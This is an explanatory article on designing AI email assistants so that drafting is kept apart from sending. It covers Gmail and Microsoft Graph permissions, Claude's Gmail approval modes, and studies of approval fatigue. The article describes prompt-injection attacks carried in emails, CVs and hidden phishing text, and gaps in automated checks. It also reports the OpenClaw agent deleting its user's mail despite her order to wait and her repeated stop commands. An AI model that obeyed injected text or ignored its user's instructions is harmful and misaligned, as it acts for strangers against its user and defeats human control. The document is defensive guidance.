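# Separating drafting from sending in AI email assistants

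## How an email assistant works and how a received message can steer it

An email assistant is a language model connected to a mailbox through tools that search, read, label, draft or send messages. People use it to sort incoming mail, summarise long exchanges and write replies. Anyone who knows an address can write to it, so much of that mail comes from strangers. Any message can contain text aimed at the assistant rather than the mailbox's owner. If the assistant acts on such text and can also send mail, a stranger can in effect use the owner's account.

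In draft/send separation, the component that reads mail and writes drafts cannot send them. A person, or a fixed rule in ordinary software, decides what leaves the mailbox. The design assumes that some message will eventually fool the model, and it limits the harm that can result. How well it does this depends on details such as which address a reply goes to and exactly what the person approves.

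### One request, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails a firm to ask whether it has paid invoice 4471, and a user at the firm types "answer the supplier's question about the invoice" into an email assistant. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides such an assistant into a language model, a framework (also called middleware) and an email service. The model only produces text. The framework is ordinary software that assembles the model's input and carries out the requests in the model's output. The email service stores the mailbox and transmits messages.

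The framework first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools into the model's input. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. In this case, the call is a search for the supplier's name and the invoice number. The framework passes the search to the email service under the user's credentials and adds the results to the model's input. A second tool call fetches the supplier's message. A third might fetch the bank's payment confirmation, since the answer depends on it. The model then writes a reply and issues a "create draft" call with recipients, a subject and a body.

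At this point the email service has stored a draft but not sent it. Sending it requires another tool call or a person clicking a button. The email service then passes the message to the recipients' mail servers.

The model's context is all the information it has at a given step. Wu and colleagues divide it into four parts: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the mailbox content retrieved so far, and the available tools. Before the first search, the mailbox part is empty, so everything in the context comes from the developer and the user. Once the search retrieves the supplier's message, the context also includes an outsider's text, and the model's next tool call depends on all of it. The same request can therefore lead to different actions depending on what the search retrieves. In the invoice example, the final context contains an outsider's text, a private bank record and,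 if the developer included one, a tool for sending mail.

### The parts of a message

An email message consists of header fields followed by a body. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) defines the fields. "From" gives the author, "To" lists the primary recipients, "Cc" lists others who get a copy, and "Bcc" lists recipients whose addresses the others should not see. Mail software may delete the Bcc line before sending the message and still deliver it to everyone on that line, so the copy in the supplier's inbox can look as if it went to the supplier alone.

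An email's Reply-To field holds the address where the author would like replies to go. Replies go to the From address by default only when Reply-To is absent. A message about invoice 4471 could show the supplier's address in From and someone else's in Reply-To. An assistant that simply replies would then send the payment details to that other address, without anyone needing to trick the model. Replying to all can add more such recipients, because many mail programs copy in the addresses that the original sender listed in To and Cc. In both cases the received email, not the user, supplied the address. Software can check a record of where an address came from, called its provenance, before a message goes out.

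The displayed headers do not determine where a message is delivered either. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, separates a message's envelope, which holds the delivery addresses, from its content, which holds the headers and body. Klensin writes that there is "no inherent relationship" between the addresses in the two, just as the address on a paper envelope need not match the one on the letter inside. A check on recipients is useful only if it covers the delivery addresses, including those for blind copies.

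The From line does not prove who wrote a message. Klensin warns that even fairly casual users can make mail appear to come from somewhere else. Many providers now check the sending domain, which helps against crude forgery, but a message from a supplier's hijacked account passes them because it does come from the supplier's domain.

A message often includes its body in two versions, one in plain text and one in HTML, the markup language of web pages, and the two need not match. HTML can also contain text that a mail program does not display, so an assistant that works from the underlying markup may take in words the user never sees. Attachments are separate parts of the message, but once the framework has extracted their text, a sentence from page nine of a PDF is in the same context as the user's request.

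Mail programs copy earlier messages into the body of a reply or forward as a quoted thread, and the latest sender can alter any of it. A paragraph under the line "On Tuesday the finance director wrote" may be something the finance director never wrote. Resnick similarly notes that forwarding, in its everyday sense, produces "an entirely new message from the forwarder". The messages stored in the mailbox are better evidence, because each is the copy that the email service received at the time. Mail programs use identifiers in the headers to link stored messages into a conversation, but the sender supplies those identifiers too, so a message's place in a conversation is not evidence that its contents are true.

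### Why text in an email can act as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, text in something the model reads, such as an email or attachment, makes the model act for the text's author instead of the user. It is indirect because the author never types anything into the assistant. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the CV, and the model does.

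Confusion between data and commands is an old problem in computing. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem in LLMs to one in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

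David C argues that no equivalent cure exists for language models. A model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Developers label which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the user's text priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models nonetheless infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. David C thinks labels and training make an attack harder but don't create a boundary between instructions and data. He is more doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction.

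David C bases this argument on how the models work, and he thinks it only "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Someone could still invent an architecture with a real boundary. But OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also calls the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying the opposite. OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, still ranks prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications in its 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

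It is therefore sensible for a designer to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The term comes from older security work, where a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them exploits. He advises putting deterministic safeguards around the model, meaning ordinary software that constrains the system's actions whatever the model outputs.

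### The attacker and the harms

The attacker considered here can only send mail to the user. The attacker does not have the user's password, has not broken into the user's computer or the email service, and cannot change the developer's instructions or the user's request. The message may come from a stranger's address or from a real correspondent's account that the attacker has taken over.

The damage such a message can do depends on the assistant's permissions. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If the assistant can search the whole mailbox and send to any address, the attacker could do nearly as much harm as with a stolen password. An attacker can do far less through an assistant that can only read the latest message and write a summary.

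David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would make the invoice request impossible to fulfill. The supplier has no right to search the user's mailbox for a bank record, so an assistant that had read the supplier's message could not do so either. Draft/send separation is a looser version of the rule, in which the assistant keeps its access to the user's mail after reading the supplier's message but cannot send.

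An injected instruction can cause three kinds of harm, and the controls do not cover them equally.

One risk is that private data leaves the mailbox. OpenAI describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a summary of unread mail, and one of the messages gets the assistant to forward tax documents to an attacker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* contains almost the same scenario, in which the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it.

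Another is a false or fraudulent message in the user's name, which OpenAI demonstrated in a test of the agent in its Atlas browser. To harden the product, OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on the agent. One of the attacks it found began with an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Atlas differs from the assistants described above because its agent operates web pages with clicks and keystrokes, so leaving a "send" tool off its list of tools would not stop it from pressing the Send button on the screen.

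The remaining harm needs no outgoing message, since the assistant can mislead its own user with a false summary or a bad draft. Infosecurity Magazine reported on phishing emails that Barracuda, an email security company, analysed in research published on October 7, 2026. The emails carried a conventional lure for the person and hidden text for the assistant. If the person ignored the lure, the hidden text could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another example, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to list changing a vendor's payment details as a priority task in its summary. The report establishes that attackers are trying this but not how often it works, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

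### Three controls

In draft/send separation, the component that reads mail and writes drafts has no permission to send. A person sends each draft, or a send gateway does. The gateway is ordinary software that checks every outgoing message and is the only component with permission to send. This addresses the first two harms, because an injected instruction can produce only a draft. *Prevent prompt injection*, documentation from Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, notes that the user can delete an injected reply with one click if it stays a draft.

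OWASP's remedies for its forwarding scenario include several ways to keep the assistant from sending email on its own. Developers can give it an extension with no send function, obtain only read permission from the email service, or require the user to review each message and press send. Read-only permission is safer than just omitting the send function, which protects only as long as no other code can reach the same credentials. But read-only permission also prevents the assistant from saving drafts, so an assistant that drafts needs a level of access between read-only and full.

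Exact-message approval is a person's consent to one fixed set of recipients, subject, body and attachments. If any of these changes, the approval is void. The sending software can detect a change by comparing the outgoing message with the approved one. This approval works best against false messages in the user's name, because few people would accidentally approve a message such as a resignation letter they didn't intend to send. It can also prevent leaks, but only if the person notices an unfamiliar address or an attachment that does not belong. OpenAI relies on something similar when it advises Atlas users to check each confirmation request before an email is sent. The weakness of this approach is that people who receive dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without checking.

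A recipient-domain restriction lets the assistant send email only to a list of approved domains (the part of an address after the @ sign). Software outside the model enforces the restriction, so no wording in an email can switch it off. This matches OWASP's advice to validate every request to another system against a security policy. The restriction mainly protects against leaks. If the attacker's domain is not on the list, the tax documents cannot reach the attacker, even if the model follows the malicious email's instructions.

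A rule against external sends (messages with at least one recipient outside the user's organisation or approved list) is much weaker against false messages. The resignation letter went to the user's own chief executive, so the rule would have let it through. In the invoice request, the supplier is outside the firm, so the assistant can answer only if the supplier's domain is on the approved list. Once it is, an attacker who controls a mailbox at the supplier can receive whatever the assistant sends to that mailbox.

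None of the three controls prevents a misleading summary. Exact-message approval helps with a misleading draft, as long as the approval screen shows the message itself and its real recipients rather than the assistant's description. With the false payment task, the user may go straight from the summary to the bank's website, so there is no outgoing email for a gateway to check. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes, but this helps only if the person approving checks sources other than the assistant's summary.

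## Google's and Microsoft's mail interfaces: where drafting can be separated from sending

Microsoft has a mail permission that lets an app write drafts but not send them. Google has no such permission for Gmail and gets a similar result by not giving the model a send tool. Users see little difference because both arrangements leave a draft in the mailbox, but the two fail in different ways.

### Tools and tokens

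A program gets into a mailbox by including an access token with every request. The token is a string of characters that the email service issues after the user or an administrator agrees to a list of permissions. The service cannot tell whether a request came from a language model, a script or someone who stole the token, so the token's permissions set the outer limit on what any code holding it can do.

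The tool list sets a narrower limit, but it applies only to the model. The framework carries out a tool call only if the developer has connected that tool. If no connected tool sends mail, a manipulated model's calls to send a message will have no effect. But the tool list doesn't restrict code that uses the token without going through the framework.

### Gmail: no send tool, but a token that can send

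Google's Gmail tool server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An AI application, such as Claude or Google's coding program Antigravity, connects to the server and offers the server's tools to the model. The server spent most of 2026 as a developer preview and became generally available on November 24, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026).

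Google's setup guide lists nine tools, none of which sends email. They search for threads, fetch a thread, list drafts and labels, add and remove labels, and create a draft. In the guide's example, the user asks for an email to a colleague, and the application puts a draft in the drafts folder for the user to review and send from Gmail.

The same guide tells developers to request two permissions, gmail.readonly and gmail.compose. Google's list of Gmail permissions describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails", and no permission on the list covers drafts alone. According to Google's reference page for the method that sends a stored draft, any one of three permissions is enough to use it, including gmail.compose. So an assistant set up as Google recommends holds a token that can send mail, and only the lack of a sending tool prevents the model from doing so.

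This matters if other code obtains the token. Developers who follow the setup guide enable the ordinary Gmail programming interface along with the tool server, so code with the token could skip the tool server, create a draft to any address and send it without showing it to the user. That code might be another plugin in the same application, or the assistant itself if, like some coding agents, it can run commands on the computer where the application stores its tokens. An injected instruction could then get the model to send email even though the tool server has no tool for sending. Whether that would work depends on how the application stores the token and which commands it lets the model run.

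The tool list can also grow. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google has documented three tools for sending, replying and forwarding, plus four for managing the mailbox. Smith found on Google's quota page that the first three "require partner access and aren't generally available". An application that offers the model whatever the server provides could gain a send tool without its developer changing anything. It is safer for the application to keep its own list of permitted tools and refuse any others.

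Google's *New* (2026), which announced the preview, also describes a server for Google Chat that can send replies. An assistant connected to both the Gmail and Chat servers can therefore send chat messages even though it cannot send email.

### Microsoft Graph: a separate permission to send

Microsoft Graph is the programming interface to Outlook mail and other Microsoft 365 data. According to Microsoft's permissions reference, Mail.ReadWrite lets an app create, read, update and delete mail but does "not include permission to send mail." Sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. If the drafting component has only Mail.ReadWrite, the email service refuses its requests to send mail, whichever tool or program makes them.

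A stolen token is still a serious problem because the thief can read the mailbox directly, without needing to email the contents anywhere. But the thief cannot email the user's colleagues in the user's name, and neither can a fooled model that gets around its tool list.

The drafter and the send gateway need separate app registrations. Graph grants permissions to a registered application, so if the two share a registration, the drafter's token may carry the gateway's permission to send. A user could still undo the separation by later granting the drafter Mail.Send on a consent screen, because Microsoft does not require an administrator's consent for that permission when an app acts for a signed-in user.

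Mail.ReadWrite also allows more than drafting requires, including deleting received mail, which Google's recommended pair of permissions does not appear to allow. An assistant on Graph therefore needs a tool list that omits deletion, just as one on Gmail needs a list that omits sending.

Mail.ReadWrite has also let apps rewrite messages after delivery, including their subject, body and recipients. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* (2026) calls this an obvious compliance problem, for example when a company searches its mail for legal evidence. It is also a problem for email assistants, because an assistant with this permission could alter the stored original, which is the best check on a quoted thread that someone may have altered.

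Microsoft is closing that gap. According to its *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026), from December 31, 2026 an app will need an administrator's consent to one of the new Mail-Advanced permissions to change those parts of a message that is not a draft. In a discussion of the change, a Microsoft product manager explained that the separate permission is partly meant to signal that the code does something security-sensitive and deserves careful review. An assistant that sorts mail and writes replies does not need it. Drafts will remain editable under Mail.ReadWrite, so the drafter will still be able to change a draft after the user has read it. Smith found that the generally available tools on Google's server cannot change a draft once they have created it, so that server avoids this problem for now.

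Microsoft's own tool servers lack much of the separation between drafting and sending that the Graph permissions offer. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* lists a tool for creating drafts alongside tools that send a draft, send a new message, reply, reply to all and delete. A developer who connects the whole server therefore gives the model the tools to send mail as well as draft it.

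Blocking tools by name is a poor way to separate drafting from sending on a newer Microsoft server, which has ten generic tools that work on paths, or addresses for kinds of data and actions. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* shows create_entity creating a draft and do_action sending one. But do_action also copies and moves items, so a developer who blocks it loses those functions too. And create_entity can make calendar events, which may send invitations to outsiders. Microsoft calls the design "Policy over scopes" because a few broad permissions apply to the whole server, while more specific rules control access by path, method and organisation. The default rules block paths that deal with authentication or the identities of applications, but otherwise allow those that begin with the signed-in user's own data, including the path for sending a draft. An organisation that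 wants drafting without sending has to write a rule against the send paths and test that the server refuses them.

Permission names can be misleading here too. The description of Microsoft's WorkIQAgent.Ask permission for this family of products includes both read and write access to the user's Microsoft 365 data, although the name sounds like permission to ask questions.

### Reader, drafts folder and send gateway

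Consider the request about invoice 4471 again, this time at a firm that uses Outlook and has built the separation in full.

1. The user asks for an answer to the supplier. The framework runs the model with a token that carries Mail.ReadWrite and no permission to send. The model can call tools to search, read and create a draft.
2. The model reads the supplier's question, finds the bank's confirmation and writes a reply. The framework records where each recipient's address came from, such as the user's request, the From line or a Reply-To field.
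3. The email service stores the reply in the drafts folder. All other software treats it as untrusted text, because the model that wrote it has also read the supplier's message.
4. The user opens the draft and presses a button to send it. The request goes to the send gateway from the user's own signed-in session, which the model cannot use.
5. The gateway fetches the draft with its own token and checks every delivery address, including blind copies. It then sends the message or refuses.

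The gateway only works if the drafter can't control it. If the drafter can set a field that marks a message as approved by the user, an injected instruction can make it do so. The gateway must also send the same version that the user saw, which it can check by comparing hashes, or short fingerprints, of the two versions.

The gateway's own permission should be limited as carefully as the drafter's. An app can hold Mail.Send either on behalf of a signed-in user or in its own right. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that an app holding it in its own right can send as any user in the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns that this includes executives and finance staff, and recommends a feature of Microsoft's email service that confines an app to chosen mailboxes. A gateway that serves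 one team should have access only to that team's mailboxes, because a flaw in a gateway with wider access could do more damage than the assistant it was built to contain.

Google's permissions don't separate drafting from sending, so on Gmail the developer has to build that boundary. One way is to put a small relay program between the AI application and Google's tool server. The relay holds the token, which the component running the model never has, and passes on only permitted tool calls. This design also fits Google's new terms, which Smith reports will require any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" to reach Gmail through Google's own servers from February 1, 2027. A developer whose gateway sends through the ordinary Gmail interface will need to find out whether that clause also covers the gateway.

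The simplest gateway is the Send button in Gmail or Outlook. The assistant leaves a draft, the user sends it from the mail program, and no additional software needs permission to send. This is probably the best choice for one person's mailbox, but the mail program will not check where an address came from or whether the assistant was supposed to write to it. Some products instead handle approval in the assistant. Claude's Gmail connector can send mail and asks for approval by default, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

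A fixed rule can replace the person for some messages. For example, the gateway could automatically send "We have received your invoice" to suppliers already in the firm's records. The model would decide only whether an email is an invoice, so the worst result is an unnecessary acknowledgement. A rule that sends any draft a second language model considers harmless is much weaker, because the attacker may have influenced the text that the second model reads.

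### Which classifications software can act on

Classification looks safer than drafting because nothing leaves the mailbox, but that depends on what the software does with the result.

A label from a fixed list is safe to apply automatically. If the model must choose "invoice", "newsletter", "personal" or "needs reply", ordinary software can check that the output is one of these four and file anything else under "unsorted". Even an attacker who fully controls the model can only mislabel a message, which the user can correct with a click.

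The developer has to choose the permitted labels carefully. Gmail treats the inbox, spam and the bin as labels, so a tool that can apply or remove any label can also hide a message or throw it away. Labels such as "verified" or "safe" are also a bad idea, because the model would be endorsing a stranger's email with no way to check it. A label can also do harm through what it triggers. If the firm's accounting software pays everything labelled "approved invoice", applying that label authorises a payment.

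Filters and forwarding rules should always require a person's approval, because they stay in place after the assistant has finished and apply to future mail. Forwarding rules also undermine the separation of drafting from sending, because the email service sends the copies without passing them through the assistant's gateway. In Gmail, the gmail.settings.basic permission covers filters. Graph has a similar permission, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, and Microsoft's description of it includes the same assurance that it does not allow sending mail. That is correct for the app's own requests, but an app can use this permission to create an inbox rule that forwards mail. An assistant that only labels and drafts needs neither permission.

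A person should also make the decision to delete a message. An attacker might want the assistant to delete a bank's fraud warning or a colleague's question about a strange request. Even if the message can be recovered from the bin, the user has to know it existed to look for it. The assistant can instead apply a label such as "suggested for deletion" and leave the message where it is. Archiving and marking as spam are reversible but hide messages similarly, so they are reasonable for newsletters but risky for anything the user might need to act on.

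### A bad draft can still get sent

With all of this in place, a fooled model can still write a bad draft, and the user may send it.

Google's setup guide suggests two requests for testing the Gmail server, and both happen to avoid the risk that text from a received message will shape an outgoing one. The first asks what a colleague called Ariel wrote about a marketing plan, so the model only reads mail. The second asks for an email telling Ariel that the user approves the plan. The user supplies the address and the message, so the model doesn't need to read any mail. A more typical request, such as "reply to Ariel's question", requires the model to read mail and write it, so it carries the risk.

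Users are most likely to approve a harmful draft when it is nearly right. For example, a reply to the supplier might correctly confirm payment of invoice 4471 but also copy in an unfamiliar address or include several extra lines of the bank record. The user asked for this draft and is probably checking whether it answers the question, which it does. The supplier's address may also look right at a glance even when it came from a Reply-To field that the attacker wrote.

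Google advises users to review every action carefully, but its guide provides no evidence that busy people do. Google also advises against having the assistant process emails from unverified sources, which is hardly practical because much of an email assistant's job is sorting mail from strangers. Developers must also screen prompts and responses for attacks, using either Google's own filter, Model Armor, or another that they document. Screening may catch crude attempts, but David C's doubts about filters apply here too.

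A better approach is to reduce what the user has to notice. The gateway can show each recipient's full address and flag any that came from a received message or that the user has never written to. It can also compare the draft with the rest of the mailbox and flag an account number or attachment copied from an unrelated message. This comparison catches exact copies but misses paraphrases. Limiting what the drafter can read reduces both kinds of leak. For example, a drafter that can open only the supplier's thread and the payment record for one invoice has little else to leak.

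The developer should also consider when the assistant writes drafts. Some assistants prepare a reply to every incoming message, so any stranger can cause a draft to appear in the user's mailbox. If the assistant drafts only on request, an attacker has to wait until the user asks for a reply and the model reads the attacker's message while writing it. The user will also have fewer drafts to check and a better idea of what each one should contain.

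## Claude's Gmail connector: from drafting to sending with approval

Anthropic's assistant Claude used to leave its drafts in Gmail for the user to send, as assistants built on Google's draft-only server do. Since August 2026 it has also been able to send them, and the main safeguard is a request for approval in the Claude app. Anthropic later changed when that request appears, so two people with the same connector can have very different protection.

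### How the connector gained the ability to send

At first Claude could only search and read mail. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) introduced the Gmail integration on April 15, 2025, as a way to ask questions about email and get answers with citations. In December 2025 Anthropic still stated on its help page that the integration could not create or modify emails. At that stage, an injected instruction could make Claude give a false answer but not save a draft in the mailbox.

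Claude could write drafts by the end of July 2026. According to Fyxer, which sells its own email assistant, the user had to send each one from Gmail. Google's consent screen mentioned permission to send email, but Anthropic explained that it had not turned on the send function. Only the lack of a working send tool kept Claude from sending, as with Google's draft-only server.

A few weeks later, on August 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in an X post, reproduced by traeai (2026), that Claude could now draft and send a reply when a user asked for one. It added, "You control when it needs your approval." In *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Schoon quoted Anthropic's help page from the time. Anthropic said there that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies or forwards, so the headline was correct only for people who had changed that setting.

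Anthropic had been more cautious with Outlook. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude gained tools for drafting and sending Outlook mail on July 7, but members of an organisation could use them only after administrators had consented to a larger set of permissions and enabled the tools.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Gmail* documentation page described the connector as unable to create, send or modify messages, and Anthropic had not changed that description by December 1. But by mid-November, Anthropic's *Gmail* directory entry listed create_draft, send_message, reply and forward among the connector's tools. The documentation page is out of date. Its description is older than the August announcement and was probably wrong even in July, when Claude could already write drafts. The tool list is the better thing to check, because an administrator who trusted the documentation page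 would see no reason to look for an approval setting. The release notes would not have helped either, since Anthropic had recorded no change to Gmail sending in them by November 12.

The connector's list of tools can change without a decision by Anthropic, which warns in the directory that it does not control which tools a connector's developer makes available. Powerdrill (2026), a software vendor's blog, noted that the directory marked the Gmail connector as made by Google. Its sending tools are therefore probably the ones for which Google requires partner access.

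### When Claude asks before sending

In late October 2026, Anthropic described approval before each send as the default, with no exception for any mode. By November 27, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described approval as the default "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic says the check "can miss risky actions".

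The condition matters because Auto mode has become a default. Anthropic said in an October 22 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but it did not list the apps. A subscriber who connected Gmail in August and has never changed a setting may therefore have gone from approving every email to approving only some, or none.

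As a result, advice from the time of the launch is out of date. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* recommended keeping the default "ask before sending" behaviour on. A user who wants to approve each email now has to choose Manual mode or, where the option is available, set the sending tools to "Always ask".

According to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a third-party training course, Claude can act without asking for approval even in Manual mode if the user has set that connector's permission to "Always allow". Someone who once chose that setting to avoid interruptions should check it before relying on Manual mode. For Claude's browser extension, Anthropic also describes a Skip mode, in which neither a person nor an automated check reviews what Claude does.

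Organisations have stronger controls. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts decide whether members may let Claude send without asking. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have also been able to choose which of a connector's tools each role can use. Giving a role create_draft but not send_message, reply or forward returns the connector to drafting only. Individual users can get much the same result by disabling tools in the chat interface. These settings limit what Claude can do with the connector, but they do not remove the permission to send that the user granted on Google's consent screen.

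The connector's tools also include create_filter. A filter keeps working after the request that created it is finished, so create_filter is worth setting to "Always ask" even for a user who lets Claude send routine replies without asking.

Claude also began to read more of what strangers send. In October it could see an attachment's details but not its contents. By November 27 it could open attachments of up to about 12 MB, although in chat the user must first turn on code execution and file creation. An instruction hidden in a PDF can now reach the model. This became possible around the time Anthropic stopped making human approval the default for many users.

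### Asking the model to wait

A user can also type "show me every email before you send it" into the chat, but this works as an approval step only if the model obeys. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's Superintelligence lab, learned this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an AI agent that she ran on a Mac mini and controlled from her phone.

Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", reproduced her account on his blog. Yue had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail anyway. Her screenshot shows her asking what was going on at 6:00 pm, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs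 to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that she stopped it only by killing all of its processes.

Yue said the same instruction had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more. She said the summary left out her instruction to wait. CoClaw, an unsigned site about OpenClaw, points out that the product's documentation does not independently confirm this cause. The agent later told Yue that it had violated her instruction, but that is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can apologise for whatever a user describes to it.

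Yue's case involved deletion rather than sending, and nobody was attacking her. It is still a good test of a requested approval because, whatever the exact cause, the only safeguard against the deletions was a sentence in the model's context. Compaction can drop such a sentence, and an injected instruction can contradict it. If ordinary software had held each delete command until Yue clicked a button, the mail would have stayed where it was even if the model had lost her instruction.

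CoClaw reports that the documentation for one OpenClaw component already described plans that wait for the user's approval before any tool runs, though nobody has established whether Yue was using it.

Her attempts to stop the agent failed for a similar reason. She was sending more text to the model when she needed to cut off its access. An email assistant needs a stop control that works however the model responds, such as a button that cancels pending tool calls or revokes the access token. This control is even more important for sending than for deleting, because a user may find a deleted message in the bin but cannot take back an email that someone has received.

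Claude's permission mode is a setting in the software, so compaction cannot erase it. In Manual mode, the software waits for the user's approval. In Auto mode, it waits for an automated check, so a review takes place whatever the model remembers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, written for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that this reviewer is a second model. The software guarantees that a review happens, but the reviewer can still make the wrong decision.

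### People stop reading approval requests

An enforced approval step gives no protection if the person approves everything. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) called human approval the best defence then available against an injected instruction to send or delete email, but did not expect it to work very well. He argued that people want an assistant to save them tedious work, and that approving its every action is tedious, so they will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He called this habit dialog fatigue and warned that it makes the safeguard "likely to catastrophically fail".

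The best measurements of how people respond to approval prompts come from Anthropic and cover a coding agent it sells, Claude Code, rather than email. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August its figure was 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading them. But Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

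Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it had a known right answer. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

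Fatigue explains some of this, but not most of it. Testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and that fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. On these numbers, fewer requests would help, but people would still approve many dangerous commands unless the requests were also easier to judge.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Emails are easier to read than shell commands, but a wrong address on a good reply is easy to miss. A study of email approvals could therefore find a catch rate well above or below 13.6%, depending on which messages it tested.

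### A person, an automated check or an administrator's rule

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got through. For shell commands in a test environment, an inattentive human reviewer therefore added almost nothing to the check.

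A person has a bigger advantage over an automated check when reviewing email. Only the user knows whether she meant to accept a supplier's new price, or whether she is still on speaking terms with someone copied on the email. An automated check has to infer this from the information it is given, which Anthropic deliberately restricts in Claude Code.

Claude Code's Auto mode has two layers. First, a probe scans tool results, such as the text of a web page, and adds a warning to the model's context if something looks like an attempt to hijack it. Then a classifier examines actions that could do harm before they run. The classifier, also a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them, and the explanations because they might lead the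 classifier to a bad decision.

If the check for email works the same way, a stranger's email could not address the classifier directly, although phrases from it might still reach the classifier in the reply that the model wrote. But the classifier also could not check where a recipient's address came from. Suppose the user asks Claude to answer the supplier about invoice 4471, and Claude calls the send tool with an address at an unfamiliar domain. The classifier would see a request to write to a supplier and an email that answers the request, but not that the address came from a Reply-To field and differs from the one in the From line. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of provenance for coding, where the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it, and accepts the loss in order to resist injection.

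The published error rates also come from coding. In March the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data somewhere it should not go. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. The same mistake could easily happen with email, because "sort this out with the supplier" could authorise a short reply or a refund.

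Auto mode's much better results against prompt injection are weaker evidence for the check than they appear. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks bypassed, so the check had very few attacks left to stop. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who optimised a message against both the current models and the check might do better.

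Unlike the other two safeguards, an administrator's rule doesn't judge the message. If a role has no sending tool, no email can get Claude to use one, and the protection doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. But the rule blocks good messages along with bad ones. A rule that only requires approval is weaker because it leaves the decision to a member who may approve requests without reading them. For an owner worried about approval fatigue, removing the forward tool is more effective than requiring approval for it.

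Anthropic wrote in March that Auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually, and in August it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Sending a contract or replying to a regulator seems to belong in the same category.

### Keeping approval for the messages that need it

One reply to Willison is that the assistant could send routine messages unreviewed and ask for approval only for external or unusual ones, so that requests are rare enough for the user to read them.

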